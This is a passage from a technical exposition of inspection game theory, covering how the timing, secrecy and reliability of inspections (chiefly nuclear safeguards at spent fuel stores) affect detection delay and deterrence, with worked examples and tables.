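A low draw of u makes both visits early and a high draw makes both late, so an early visit is never followed by a late one, which would leave a long gap. If the first visit has already taken place when an operator starts on day 73, for example, u must have been low, so the second visit will be early too. If the inspector instead drew a separate random number for each visit, with the same windows and the same probabilities within them, the expected delay for a start on day 73 would rise from 78 days to 95.

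An operator who notices the first visit and knows the formula can work out u, and with it the date of the second visit. If he then starts the violation as the inspector leaves, the delay is at least 134 days, whereas two evenly spaced visits announced in advance would limit it to 122. Diamond's schedule is therefore suitable only where the operator cannot observe the visits.

### What an average of 78 days hides

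Avenhaus and Krieger apply the schedule to a European store of spent fuel and set the conversion time at three months, or one quarter. With one visit, the expected delay is 1.47 quarters, or 4.4 months (the study misprints this as 3.4). With two, it is 0.856 quarters, or 78 days. They note that if visits were limited to quarterly dates, the expected delay would never fall below one quarter, however many visits the inspector made. They conclude that two visits at freely chosen times satisfy the IAEA's primary goals.

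This conclusion is too generous, because 78 days is only an average. If the operator starts on day 273, 92 days before the final inspection, there is only a 16 per cent chance under the two-visit schedule that the second visit comes after he starts. Otherwise, the violation runs for the full 92 days, just over a quarter of a year. His expected delay is still 78 days, as it is for any start up to the cut-off, but he has an 84 per cent chance of remaining undetected past a three-month deadline.

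An operator who wanted the longest delay would have no reason to prefer day 273 to any earlier date, but one who needed three months would choose day 273.

### When long delays do more harm

The harm from a violation often grows faster than the delay in detecting it, but in the models so far, every extra day adds the same loss for the inspector. Rothenstein and Zamir note that pollution becomes more serious the longer it lasts, and that in extreme cases the damage may be irreversible. Their model still keeps the loss proportional to time.

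Diamond's more general method allows any continuous loss that rises with the delay. *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* includes a numerical procedure for finding the best schedule, in which one random number still fixes all the inspection dates.

For a single visit and a loss equal to the square of the delay, the indifference argument can still be solved by hand. An operator who escapes the visit at time s now gains (t0 − s)² instead of t0 − s. When he postpones his start by a small amount, he loses that amount times twice the expected delay, because a square grows at twice the rate of its base. The condition becomes

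q(s)(t0 − s)² = 2 × (expected delay from starting at s)

and its solution is

q(t) = 2/[3(t0 − t)] + 4c³/[3(t0 − t)⁴]

where c = 0.414 t0 is the time left at the cut-off. In a year, the last possible visit moves forward from day 231 to day 214. Very early visits also become rarer. The probability of a visit in the first 60 days falls from 18 to 14 per cent. A very early visit leaves most of the year for a violation that starts after it, and a very late one gives a long run to a violation that started on the first day. The squared loss penalises both heavily, so the inspector moves its visits towards the middle. An inspector who cared only about the longest possible delay would go all the way and simply come in the middle of the year.

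The operator starts the violation at once with a probability of 45 per cent instead of 37, because only an early start can give him a very long delay.

Schedules can be compared under the squared loss by finding the certain delay that would do as much harm as each schedule does against the operator's best reply. This delay is 151 days for the best schedule, 164 days for the schedule that minimises the expected delay (where the operator's best start is day 96), and 183 days for an announced visit in the middle of the year. An inspector who wrongly assumes that harm is proportional to delay therefore keeps more than half, but not all, of the benefit of randomising.

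A deadline is outside Diamond's general assumptions, because the loss then jumps at the critical time instead of rising continuously.

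## When the operator can see the inspections

The operator can see most on-site inspections, even unannounced ones, because somebody has to let the inspectors in and escort them. He can wait until they leave and then start the violation.

Diamond's schedule for hidden visits is unsuitable against such an operator, so the inspector needs a different plan.

### Why equal spacing is best

Suppose the inspector fixes the dates of its k visits at the start of the interval. The operator does not know the dates, but he sees each visit as it happens and can then start the violation or wait. The value of this game is t0/(k + 1). The proof gives a plan for each player that guarantees this value.

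The inspector spaces its visits evenly, as it would if it announced them. This divides the interval into k + 1 gaps of length t0/(k + 1), and no violation can go undetected for longer than one gap.

The operator picks one of the k + 1 gaps, each with probability 1/(k + 1), and starts the violation at its beginning, which is time 0 for the first gap and just after the previous visit for each later one. The delay is the length of that gap. The gaps always add up to t0, so the expected delay is t0/(k + 1), wherever the inspector has put its visits.

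For example, three evenly spaced visits divide a year into four gaps of three months. Visits at the end of months 1, 2 and 3 leave gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 9 months, which also average three.

The operator only has to count visits to decide when to start the violation. With three visits to come, he starts at once with probability 1/4. If he has not yet started, he starts after the first visit with probability 1/3, after the second with probability 1/2, and after the third with certainty. The overall probability that he starts in any given gap is 1/4.

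If visits were evenly spaced, the operator would get the same delay before detection by always waiting until after the last interim visit to violate. But an inspector who expected this would make that visit just before the final inspection, leaving almost no delay.

### Surprise does not shorten the delay

The operator's guarantee holds for any inspection dates, even if the inspector draws them at random and keeps them secret, so the inspector loses nothing by publishing its dates for the year. Practitioners often resist this conclusion because a random schedule seems to keep a potential violator in doubt. In 2001 Sanborn contrasted this appeal of random inspections in nuclear safeguards with the difficulty of carrying them out and the burden they put on plants.

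Avenhaus and Krieger add that the inspector may still randomise, as long as the average dates are the evenly spaced ones. But their model lets the operator start a violation only at the beginning of the interval or right after a visit. An operator who can start at any moment may exploit a random schedule.

Suppose the single visit comes at the end of month 3 or month 9 with equal probability, so its average date is mid-year. The operator waits until month 3. If the visit comes then, he starts as soon as the inspectors leave and has nine months. If it does not, he knows it will come at month 9, so he starts anyway and has six months. He averages seven and a half months, compared with six if the visit always comes at mid-year. If the visit is equally likely on any day of the year, the operator expects exactly six months whatever he does, the same as with the fixed date.

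Surprise can still help, because an operator with notice of a visit may be able to hide a violation that is under way. The game leaves this out by assuming that every visit finds any ongoing violation.

### What hiding the visits is worth

The table compares the two games over a 365-day year. The last column gives the number of visible visits that would produce the same expected delay as the hidden ones.

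| Visits | Hidden: share of interval | Visible: share of interval | Hidden: days | Visible: days | Visible visits needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.500 | 134 | 183 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.214 | 0.333 | 78 | 122 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.250 | 55 | 91 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.091 | 18 | 33 | 19.7 |

The last column comes from setting Diamond's approximation for the delay with k hidden visits, t0/(2k + 2/3), equal to t0/(m + 1), the delay with m visible ones. This gives m = 2k − 1/3, which must be rounded up to a whole number of visits. The inspector therefore needs 2, 4, 6 and 20 visible visits to do at least as well as with 1, 2, 3 and 10 hidden ones.

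An inspectorate that cares only about the expected delay should therefore be willing to pay almost twice as much for a visit the operator cannot notice as for one it can.

### Planning step by step

An inspector could also choose each date only after the previous visit. Avenhaus and Krieger found that this does not change the expected delay in the cases solved so far.

When inspections are perfect, the game continues after a visit only if the visit found nothing, so the inspector can work out in advance what it would do next. A step-by-step plan is therefore equivalent to a timetable set at the start. An inspector that divides the remaining time evenly after each visit arrives at the same dates as before. The same reasoning applies to hidden visits, although theorists have solved only one such game with more than one visit, and it has two visits and four possible dates.

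A false alarm could help the inspector, because once it has cleared up the alarm, it knows that no violation has started. It cannot know this after a quiet visit if visits sometimes miss violations. Yet in the game with two visits, the inspector's planned dates and both players' expected payoffs are the same whether or not it can react to what it learns. Only the operator's probabilities change. Avenhaus and Krieger suggest that the operator adjusts them to cancel the inspector's advantage, but they are not fully satisfied with this explanation.

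### Inspections on fixed dates

If the operator can see the visits, restricting them to a few dates does not lengthen the expected delay. With quarterly dates and two visits, even spacing would put the visits at months 4 and 8, which are not quarterly dates. The inspector can instead choose one of the three pairs of dates (3 and 6, 3 and 9, or 6 and 9) with equal probability. The first visit then comes at month 4 on average and the second at month 8, so the expected delay is four months, the same as without the restriction.

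When visits are hidden, having fewer possible dates does delay detection. Suppose one hidden visit may take place at the end of any of the first eleven months of the year. For each of the first seven months, the inspector's best probability of visiting is one divided by the number of months left in the year, which gives 1/11 for month 1, 1/10 for month 2 and 1/9 for month 3. These seven probabilities add up to 94 per cent. Month 8 gets the remaining 6 per cent, and the inspector never comes later. The operator starts the violation at once with probability 4/11, or 36 per cent, and the expected delay before detection is 4.7 months.

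These probabilities resemble the continuous density 1/(t0 − t). Krieger proved that, as the number of possible dates grows, the expected delay and both players' probabilities converge to those of the continuous game. The last date on which the inspector might visit converges unevenly to 63.2 per cent of the interval. It falls at 60 per cent with four possible dates, 71 per cent with six and 62.5 per cent with seven.

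The result needed a proof because the detection delay jumps when the start of the violation moves past the inspection date. Continuous games with such jumps may have no solution, so Krieger could not assume that a finely divided calendar behaves like continuous time.

### Several facilities

A state often has more facilities than an inspectorate can visit in a year. Suppose it has M facilities. The inspector thoroughly inspects all of them on the same day at the start of the interval and again at the end, and has k interim visits to spread among them. The operator, here the state, sees every visit and starts one violation in one facility.

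Counting gaps again gives the answer. Each facility has its own timeline of length t0. Without interim visits there are M gaps, one for each facility, and each visit splits one gap in two. There are then M + k gaps with a total length of M × t0. An operator who picks each gap with equal probability can therefore guarantee himself an expected delay of

M × t0/(M + k)

The operator either starts the violation at once in one of the facilities, or waits for a visit and then starts it in the facility the inspectors have just left.

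The inspector can keep the expected delay from exceeding this figure. It spaces its visits t0/(M + k) apart, so that the last one comes M spacings before the final inspection, and it chooses the facility at random each time, including the one it has just visited. A violation that starts right after the last visit runs for M spacings. If one visit remains when the violation starts, that visit comes one spacing later and finds the violation with probability 1/M. Otherwise the violation runs for another M spacings. The expected delay is 1 + (1 − 1/M) × M = M spacings, the same as when no visits remain. Repeating the calculation gives M spacings for any number of remaining visits.

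The expected delay depends only on the ratio of visits to facilities. With five facilities, it is ten months for one visit a year, six months for five visits and four months for ten. The last two figures are the same as for one and two visits at a single facility. The inspector can publish its dates but has to keep secret which facility it will visit. If it has as many visits as facilities, it can also inspect all of them on the same day in the middle of the year, and then it doesn't need to keep anything secret.

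The counting argument assumes perfect inspections. For inspections that may miss a violation, Avenhaus and Krieger conjectured the general solution in 2013 but could not prove it until their 2020 monograph. The work came out of a problem at European spent fuel stores, where inspectors were supposed to visit each store with a probability of at least 20 per cent a year. Inspectors who make only one visit a year to a group of six or more stores cannot satisfy this rule, because at least one store will have a probability of 1/6 or less of being visited.

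A referee of the monograph suggested treating the facilities as one and counting a visit to the wrong facility as an inspection that missed the violation. This shortcut gives the right dates and the right expected delay, but the operator would choose a facility at random after each visit instead of the one just inspected, and the inspector could exploit that. With two facilities and two visits, the expected delay should be six months. If the operator follows the shortcut and the inspector keeps its dates but never visits the same facility twice, the delay falls to five and a quarter months.

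### Patrols

A patrol has no year-end inspection or fixed number of visits, but it is limited by the time it takes to travel between places. In *Minimizing Expected Intrusion Detection Time in Adversarial Patrolling*, Klaška, Kučera and colleagues (2022) studied a defender who moves endlessly between targets while an attacker watches every move and chooses when and where to strike. They measure damage as the time until discovery multiplied by the value of the target, whereas earlier patrol models usually gave each target a deadline and counted an attack as caught if the defender arrived in time, as in a critical-time game. They have in mind attacks such as arson or a hole in a fuel tank, where the damage grows by the hour.

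The attacker even sees which road the defender takes next, so random movement by the defender can help the attacker. Suppose three equally valuable targets lie on a line, one hour apart. A defender who walks back and forth returns to each end every four hours, so an attacker who strikes an end as the defender leaves it has four hours. If the defender instead tosses a coin at the middle target to decide which end to visit, the attacker can wait until the defender sets off towards one end and then strike the other. The defender needs two hours to return to the middle and, because of the coin, another three on average to reach the attacked end, which gives the attacker an average of five hours.

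Most maps do not have such an obvious best route, because roads differ in length and targets in value. In principle, the defender's next step may depend on everywhere it has been so far, which no computer could store for an endless patrol. Klaška and colleagues proved that a best strategy always exists, and that a defender who remembers only a limited amount about its past moves can get as close to it as it likes. Their program searches for such strategies by starting with random probabilities for each move and adjusting them step by step to reduce the damage from the worst attack. It finds good patrols, but not necessarily the best one.

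### Predictable or random timing

The delay game assumes that a violation will occur. Economists usually ask how to prevent one at the lowest cost, and in that case the choice between fixed and random inspection dates can matter even when the inspected party sees every visit. Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, give a condition under which each is optimal.

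In their model, an employer hires an agent for a project that can end in success or disaster. At every moment the agent secretly works or shirks. Success arrives at rate λG while he works, and disaster at rate λB while he shirks. Each inspection costs the employer a fixed amount and, in the simplest version, reveals whether the agent has ever shirked. If he has, he loses his job. The employer commits to the cheapest rule for timing inspections that keeps the agent working until he succeeds.

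- If λG is greater than λB, the employer should inspect at regular intervals.
- If λG is less than λB, it should inspect at random, with the same chance of an inspection at every moment, however long ago the last one was.
- If the two rates are equal, both rules cost the same.

The employer pays for an inspection only if the project is still running when the inspection is due. When λG is the greater rate, shirking prolongs the project. A distant inspection therefore deters a shirking agent, who will probably still be in his job when it comes. An honest agent will often have succeeded by then, so the employer never pays for it. Random timing would waste money on early inspections.

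When λB is the greater rate, a shirking agent will probably cause a disaster before a distant inspection comes, so only the prospect of an early inspection deters him. With random timing, an inspection could always come soon, even just after the last one.

Their formulas show how much the choice between regular and random inspections can affect the cost. Suppose that, without inspections, a lifetime of shirking is worth twice as much to the agent as a lifetime of work, and that the rates, each including the rate at which both sides discount the future, are 2 a year for work and 1 a year for shirking. The employer then has to inspect every 8.3 months at regular intervals, or once a year on average at random. Random timing costs 50 per cent more, despite the longer average gap, because some inspections come early. If the two rates are swapped, the employer has to inspect every 4.2 months at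 regular intervals, or every six months on average at random, and random timing is 17 per cent cheaper. In more extreme cases the difference in cost can be arbitrarily large.

The delay game is closest to the case of equal rates, because only detection ends it, whatever the operator does. In both, the inspector gains nothing from random dates. If a violation instead ends the contest once it succeeds, as when a state completes a weapon, cheating shortens the relationship, as a disaster does, and honest behaviour does not. Ball and Knoepfle's condition then implies that random inspections would deter cheating at lower cost. The analogy is loose, because the employer in their model cares about the cost of deterrence but not about how quickly it discovers a violation.

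The recommendation also depends on what evidence shirking leaves behind. If evidence builds up slowly, an inspection soon after the last one is unlikely to reveal anything new, so the employer should space its inspections out. When λB is the greater rate, the best rule may then be to wait a fixed period after each inspection, plus a random time, before the next one. If the evidence builds up slowly enough, regular intervals are best even when λB is greater.

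Random timing regains its advantage if the agent can remove evidence of shirking by working again. If he knew the inspection date, he could shirk for most of the interval and catch up just before the inspection. Ball and Knoepfle show that if evidence disappears fast enough, the employer should inspect at random even when λG is the greater rate. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when a plant operator can borrow material from elsewhere to fill a gap in his store before an announced visit.

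## Inspections that miss violations or raise false alarms

In the games so far, every visit detects any violation under way. Avenhaus and Krieger also consider games in which each interim visit misses a violation with the same probability β, whatever happened at earlier visits. The final inspection still detects any violation.

### One hidden visit

With one hidden visit, the operator still weighs a small loss of delay against the chance of slipping past the inspector. But the visit he slips past would have caught him only with probability 1 − β, so his gain from escaping shrinks from t0 − s to (1 − β)(t0 − s). The condition that makes him indifferent between starting dates becomes

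q(s)(1 − β)(t0 − s) = 1

The inspector's probability density is now higher at every date, so it reaches a total probability of 1 sooner and the visits come earlier. The cut-off, after which neither player acts, moves to t0(1 − 1/e^(1−β)), and the expected delay is

t0/e^(1−β)

With β = 0.1, this is 0.41 t0, or 148 days if t0 is one year, and the last possible visit moves earlier, from day 231 to day 217. With β = 0.5, it is 0.61 t0, or 221 days, and the last possible visit is on day 144.

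The visits come earlier because starting at once has become more attractive to the operator. The visit may now miss a violation that begins on the first day, which would then run all year. The probability that the operator starts at once still equals the value of the game as a share of the interval, so at β = 0.5 he starts at once 61 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent when visits are perfect.

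### Several hidden visits

For two hidden visits the expected delay has a closed form:

t0/[e^(1−β) × (e^(1−β) − (1 − β)²)]

The result is 0.214 t0 for perfect visits, as before, and it rises to 0.246 t0 for β = 0.1 and 0.434 t0 for β = 0.5. Two visits that each miss half of all violations are therefore worse than one perfect visit, which gives 0.368 t0.

For more visits, Diamond's functions need a new growth condition, because a violation that survives one visit may also survive the next:

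hn′(x) = (1 − β)hn(x) − (1 − β)² × [hn−1(x) + βhn−2(x) + … + β^(n−2)h1(x)]

The starting values follow the same rule as before, and the expected delay is again t0/hk(1). (The monograph prints hn inside the bracket instead of the earlier functions, but its two-visit case has h1 there, so this looks like a slip.)

Avenhaus and Krieger present the result for more than one visit as a conjecture. The inspector's schedule still guarantees an expected delay no longer than the formula gives, because the expected delay is the same for any violation that starts up to the cut-off and shorter for one that starts later. The unproved part is that no other schedule can guarantee a shorter delay.

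### Visible visits

The case of visible visits is simpler, and here the proof covers any number of visits. Suppose the inspector makes one visit at time t1. An operator who starts at once expects a delay of (1 − β)t1 + βt0, and one who waits until the inspectors leave gets t0 − t1. The inspector sets the two equal, which gives

t1 = t0(1 − β)/(2 − β)

If a single interim visit is certain to detect any violation under way, the best time for it is the middle of the year. If it has a 50% chance of missing the violation (β = 0.5), the best time is the end of month 4, and the expected detection delay is eight months. With a mid-year visit, an operator who started a violation in January could expect it to go undetected for nine months.

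With k visits, the expected delay is

t0/[1 + k(1 − β)]

The visits are still evenly spaced, but they all come earlier, so the gap before the final inspection is longer than the others. The formula depends on k and β only through the product k(1 − β), so ten visits that each catch half of all violations are as good as five perfect ones.

The table gives the expected delay in days for a year of 365 days.

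| Miss probability | One hidden visit | One visible visit | Two hidden visits | Two visible visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 134 | 183 | 78 | 122 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 192 | 90 | 130 |
| 0.5 | 221 | 243 | 158 | 183 |

Keeping the date of a visit secret helps less when the visit is less reliable. With one visit, secrecy shortens the delay before detection by 26 per cent if the visit catches every violation, but by only 9 per cent if it misses half of them.

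The inspector should go more often to facilities where a visit is more likely to miss a violation, because otherwise the operator would always violate there. Suppose the inspector can make one visible visit to one of two stores. A visit to store A finds any violation, but a visit to store B misses half of them. The inspector should go to B with probability 2/3, at the end of month 3, and the expected delay is then nine months wherever the operator violates. In general, the probability of choosing a facility should be proportional to 1/(1 − β), where β is the probability that a visit there misses a violation.

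### Checking a sample of seals

In their study for the European Commission, Avenhaus and Krieger apply the models that allow for missed violations to two plants at Lingen in Germany, a spent fuel store and a fuel element factory. The store keeps its fuel in sealed casks. Stores of this kind hold between 80 and 190 casks, and a single cask contains more than a significant quantity of plutonium, so in the worst case the inspectors have to find one broken seal.

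The casks are hot and radioactive, and an inspector has to go up about six metres on a lifting platform to replace a metal seal. Checking a seal takes about five minutes inside the hall, and a one-day visit leaves only two or three hours for this work, so an inspector can check roughly 24 to 36 seals. In a store with 100 casks, a random sample of 30 misses a single broken seal with probability 0.7.

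With three interim visits a year and 30 seals checked each time, the expected delay is 12/(1 + 3 × 0.3) = 6.3 months, compared with three months if inspectors checked every seal. The best times for the visits are about 1.9, 3.8 and 5.7 months into the year, with no more until the final inspection.

When a single seal is broken, the chance of finding it is the sample size divided by the number of casks, so the expected delay depends only on the total number of seals checked in the year. Three visits with 30 seals each and nine visits with 10 seals each give the same expected delay, so the inspectorate might as well choose the plan with less travel.

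This changes if the operator has to tamper with several items. In the monograph, Avenhaus and Krieger consider an operator who must falsify three of 100 items to obtain a significant quantity, and an inspector who wants an expected detection delay of 2.9 months. Three visits are not enough, because the expected delay would be three months even if no visit ever missed a violation. With four or more, the inspector can choose between visiting more often and checking more items each time.

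| Visits | Highest acceptable miss probability | Items checked per visit | Items checked per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.22 | 40 | 160 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 28 | 140 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 22 | 132 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 18 | 126 |

The yearly total falls as visits become more frequent because, with three falsified items, each additional check in the same sample adds less to the chance of finding at least one of them. Four visits are cheapest if the fixed cost of a visit exceeds that of checking 20 items, and five if it equals that of checking between 8 and 20. At five minutes per item, a sample of 40 takes three hours and twenty minutes, more than a one-day visit to the Lingen store allows. If the same limit applied here, the inspector would need at least five visits.

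Other safeguards can also reduce the miss probability. If cameras and seals fail independently, the chance that both miss a violation is the product of their miss probabilities. Adding cameras that miss one violation in five (an invented figure) would cut the miss probability from 0.7 for seals alone to 0.14. Electronic seals that inspectors can read from outside the hall would remove the limit on checking time.

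### When the delay is short enough to deter

To say whether inspections deter, the model needs the operator's gains and losses. He gains r for each unit of time that his violation remains undetected, and loses S, the sanction, when the inspector finds it. A violation that lasts for a time D therefore brings him

rD − S

and compliance brings him nothing. Since the final inspection finds every violation, he always pays S in the end, and only the delay varies. He complies if the expected delay is shorter than S/r, the time he needs to earn back the sanction.

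Avenhaus and Krieger give an example with a single perfect visit, an interval of t0 = 6 and S/r = 2.5. If the inspector draws the visit date at random from the optimal distribution and keeps it secret, the operator's expected detection delay is at most 6/e ≈ 2.21. This is less than 2.5, so the operator complies. If the inspector always comes at time 3, the operator can start violating at time 0 for a delay of 3, which is more than 2.5, so he gains by violating.

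In this example, a hidden random date makes the difference to deterrence only if S/r lies between 2.21 and 3. With a smaller sanction, one visit cannot deter a violation, whatever its date. A fixed date is enough if the sanction is larger, and it does not have to be exactly in the middle. If S/r is 3.5, any date from 2.5 to 3.5 deters.

Missed violations narrow this range. The random schedule barely deters an operator with S/r = 2.5 when β = 0.12, and no longer deters the operator when β = 0.13.

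If the operator sees the visits, he complies when t0/[1 + k(1 − β)] is less than S/r. The number of visits therefore has to satisfy

k > (rt0/S − 1)/(1 − β)

Suppose the sanction cancels three months of the gains from a violation. To deter violations, the inspector then needs four visits a year if every visit detects any violation under way, and seven if each visit misses half of all violations.

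If there are no false alarms, the schedule that minimises the expected delay is also the best deterrent, and the inspector can use it without knowing S or r. But to know whether its visits deter anyone, or how many it needs, an inspectorate must estimate both. It also has to be sure that detection leads to the sanction, because the operator will expect a smaller S if governments often fail to act on a discovery.

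### What false alarms change

Inspections that rely on measurement also raise false alarms, with probability α. In the monograph's model, a further investigation always clears up the alarm, and the game then continues. The operator loses F from the alarm, for example because he has to stop production, and the inspector loses money and credibility. The payoffs are as follows, where a is the inspector's loss per unit of delay and g is its loss from a false alarm.

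| Outcome | Operator | Inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Violation with detection delay D | rD − S | −aD |
| Compliance and a false alarm | −F | −g |
| Compliance and no false alarm | 0 | 0 |

The model assumes that F < S < rt0, since otherwise the operator would never violate. The inspector's best outcome is now compliance without any alarm. Both players plan in advance. Because the game is not zero-sum, its solution is a Nash equilibrium, the counterpart of a saddle point.

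For one hidden visit with both kinds of error, the operator complies if

t0/e^(1−β) + (αF/r) × [1 − 1/e^(1−β)]/(1 − β) < S/r

The first term is the expected delay with misses alone. The second arises because false alarms give violators an advantage. Once a violation is under way, an inspector can only detect it or miss it, so an operator who starts before the visit avoids the loss that a false alarm would cause a compliant operator.

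The second term is usually small. In the example with t0 = 6 and S/r = 2.5, taking β = 0.1, α = 0.05 and F/r = 0.5 gives a first term of 2.44 and a second term of 0.02, so the visit still deters a violation. The inspector's best schedule now depends slightly on F/r, but it remains best whether or not the operator complies.

Rothenstein and Zamir studied a different effect of false alarms. In their model nobody pays for an alarm, so the game is still zero-sum, but a false alarm tells the operator that the inspector has used up its only visit. He then starts the violation at once and is safe until the final inspection. The expected delay becomes

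t0 × [α + (1 − β)(1 − α)^((1−β+α)/α)]/(1 − β + α)

With β = 0.1, an α of 0.05 raises the expected delay from 0.407 t0 to 0.410 t0, an increase of slightly more than a day if t0 is one year.

Avenhaus and Krieger call the zero-sum version unrealistic because false alarms harm both sides. That version omits this harm but lets the operator exploit an alarm. Their own game with one hidden visit includes the harm, but the operator fixes his plan at the start and cannot exploit an alarm. Both effects are small at ordinary values of the false-alarm probability α.

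### False alarms at visible visits

Avenhaus and Canty solved the game with visible visits and both kinds of error in 2005, for any number of visits and with an inspector who chooses each date after the previous visit. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, the operator complies with one visit if

(t0 + αF/r)/(2 − β) < S/r

and with two visits if

[t0 + (3 − β)αF/r]/(3 − 2β) < S/r

If an inspector makes two visits in a 12-month year, with α = 0.05, β = 0.1 and a false-alarm cost equal to one month's gain, the sanction has to outweigh 4.34 months of gains. The figure would be four months with no errors and 4.29 months with only misses, so misses account for most of the increase.

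Whether the inspector can react to a false alarm affects only the operator's probabilities; the dates and the payoffs stay the same. When the inspector cannot react, an operator who has not yet started violating does so after the first visit with probability 1/2. When the inspector can react, it knows after a false alarm that the operator has been honest so far, and the operator then starts with probability 1/(2 − β). After a quiet visit, he starts with probability slightly below 1/2. With the error rates above, these probabilities are 52.6 and 49.9 per cent, and their average, weighted by how often a false alarm occurs, is exactly one half.

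False alarms can also make the schedule unusable. As αF/r grows, the formula for two visits makes the first visit earlier, until it falls before the start of the year. This happens in one of the monograph's examples, with β = 0.3 and a sanction large enough to deter. The inspector must then choose other dates that are neither too early nor too late to deter. Because F is smaller than rt0, the problem arises only if α is very large, above 28 per cent for any β up to one half.

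Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that planners can ignore false alarms when setting inspection dates, even though resolving them may cause real trouble. Their study for the European Commission omits false alarms for this reason and because checking seals rarely produces one that inspectors cannot resolve on the spot.

### Choosing the false-alarm probability

False alarms matter more when the inspector chooses how sensitive its test is. Suppose it measures a quantity with normally distributed errors and raises an alarm above some threshold. The threshold determines both the false-alarm probability α and the miss probability β. In the monograph's example, a violation shifts the reading by 1.5 standard deviations. The conventional α values of 1 and 5 per cent then give miss probabilities of 80 and 56 per cent respectively.

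The difference can decide whether the operator complies. In a year with one hidden visit, r = 9, S = 6 and F = 1.5, the sanction cancels eight months of gains. At α = 1 per cent the expected delay is 9.8 months, so the operator does better to violate. At 5 per cent it is 7.7 months, and the operator does better to comply, even though false alarms slightly favour violating. The better choice switches at about 4.3 per cent.

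No choice of α deters the operator if the gain rate is too high. With r = 15, the sanction cancels only 4.8 months of gains, and he violates at every α. A visit that made no errors would deter him, since its expected delay is 4.4 months. For some lower gain rates, only a middle range of α deters him. A very sensitive test can be worse than a moderately sensitive one because it raises more false alarms against an operator who complies.

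### Announcing the test in advance

If the operator complies, every alarm is false and lowers the inspector's payoff by g, so the inspector would prefer to set α to zero. But a test that never raises an alarm never finds a violation, so the operator would violate again. Compliance is therefore not stable if the inspector chooses α in secret. Some related games have equilibria in which the operator sometimes complies and sometimes violates.

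The inspector can avoid this by announcing α and committing to it. Economists call this leadership. Stackelberg introduced the idea in 1934 to explain how firms set prices, and Maschler applied it to inspections in 1966. Leadership suits inspectors because they can publish their procedures and keep to them, while an operator who plans a violation can hardly announce it.

Announcing a mixed strategy changes nothing in a zero-sum game, and it matters only in special cases when inspections can miss violations but not raise false alarms. When false alarms are possible, an announcement can lead an operator to comply who would otherwise violate. In the example with r = 9, suppose the inspector loses 10 for each year that a violation goes undetected and 3 for each false alarm. Just below α = 4.3 per cent, the operator violates and the inspector's expected loss is about 6.6, while just above it the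 operator complies and the expected loss falls to 0.13. The inspector's best announcement is therefore the smallest α that deters violation.

Avenhaus and Krieger regard this method as mainly of theoretical interest, since it requires knowing both players' payoffs and nobody had yet used it in practice. An inspector who is unsure of the payoffs should not aim for the exact threshold, because the losses on the two sides of it are so unequal. With α = 10 per cent, the inspector would expect to lose 0.30 to false alarms instead of 0.13, but would deter an operator with a gain rate of up to 10.6 instead of 9.

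## Detection within a critical time, and how many inspections deter

A critical-time game suits an operator who needs a fixed amount of time, such as a state turning diverted plutonium into metal parts for a weapon. In *Timely inspection and deterrence*, Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus (2001) asked when inspections deter such an operator.

In their game, the operator either complies throughout the L periods, each one critical time long, or starts one violation at the beginning of a period. The inspector makes k inspections, fewer than L, each at the end of a period. Only an inspection at the end of the period in which the violation starts is in time, and it detects the violation with probability 1 − β. Earlier inspections come before the violation, and later ones come after it has succeeded. Both players plan in advance, as they do when inspections are hidden.

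The operator gains G if the violation succeeds, loses S if the inspector detects it in time, and gets nothing if he complies. G is a single sum rather than a daily rate. Since the game ends with the critical time, G should allow for any punishment that follows a late discovery.

Neither player would gain by acting at times other than the boundaries between periods. Whenever the operator starts a violation, exactly one period end falls within the next critical time, so he always faces one possible inspection. The L violations that could start at the beginnings of periods do not overlap, so whenever the inspector comes, a single inspection can catch only one of them in time.

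### Two periods and one inspection

The smallest game has two periods and one inspection. The table shows whether the inspection is in time.

| Violation starts | Inspection at the end of period 1 | Inspection at the end of period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of period 1 | In time | Too late |
| Start of period 2 | Too early | In time |

The inspector wants to pick the same period as the operator, and the operator wants to pick the other one. The best strategy for each is to choose either period with probability 1/2. The inspection is then in time with probability 1/2 and detects the violation in time with probability (1 − β)/2.

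If inspections are perfect, an operator who violates gains G half the time and loses S the other half, so he complies if S is greater than G. If inspections can miss a violation, S must be larger to deter him. Suppose S is one and a half times G. If the chance of a miss, β, is 0.1, the chance of timely detection is 45 per cent and he would lose 0.125 G on average by violating, so he complies. If β is 0.25, the chance of timely detection is 37.5 per cent and he would gain about 0.06 G, so he violates.

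### The deterrence threshold

For any number of periods, the operator picks each period with probability 1/L, and the inspector arranges its visits so that it inspects at the end of each period with probability k/L. The chance of timely detection is

(1 − β)k/L

Neither player can improve on this. Every period is equally risky for the operator, and wherever the inspector puts its k inspections, they cover k of L equally likely periods. A violation therefore brings the operator G − (G + S)(1 − β)k/L on average, and he complies if

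k/L > 1/[(1 − β)(1 + S/G)]

Avenhaus and Krieger illustrate the rule with a night watchman who guards a museum for a twelve-hour shift. A burglar needs a quarter of an hour, about as long as one of the watchman's rounds, so the shift has 48 periods. If the watchman never misses a burglar and S/G is 3, the threshold is 1/4, or 12 rounds a night. Exactly 12 rounds leave the burglar indifferent, and a thirteenth deters him. An average of about one round an hour is therefore enough, although a burglar who tried anyway would escape about three times in four.

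An inspectorate with a critical time of one month has 12 periods in a year. If S/G is again 3 and β is 0.1, it needs more than 12/(0.9 × 4) = 3.3 inspections, so four. These have only a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation in time, but the operator stands to lose three times what he could gain, so a violation leaves him 0.2 G worse off on average. Deterrence doesn't require inspecting every month, which would raise the chance to 90 per cent.

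A weak sanction can make deterrence impossible. If S/G is 0.1 and β is still 0.1, the threshold is 1.01, which no schedule can reach because it can inspect at most every period. Even with twelve inspections, the operator would gain 0.01 G on average by violating. In general, inspections can deter only if S/G is greater than β/(1 − β), which is 0.11 in this example. With perfect inspections, the inspectorate would need eleven to deter him.

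The table gives the number of inspections that deter in a year of 12 periods.

| S/G | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | none | none |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | none |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

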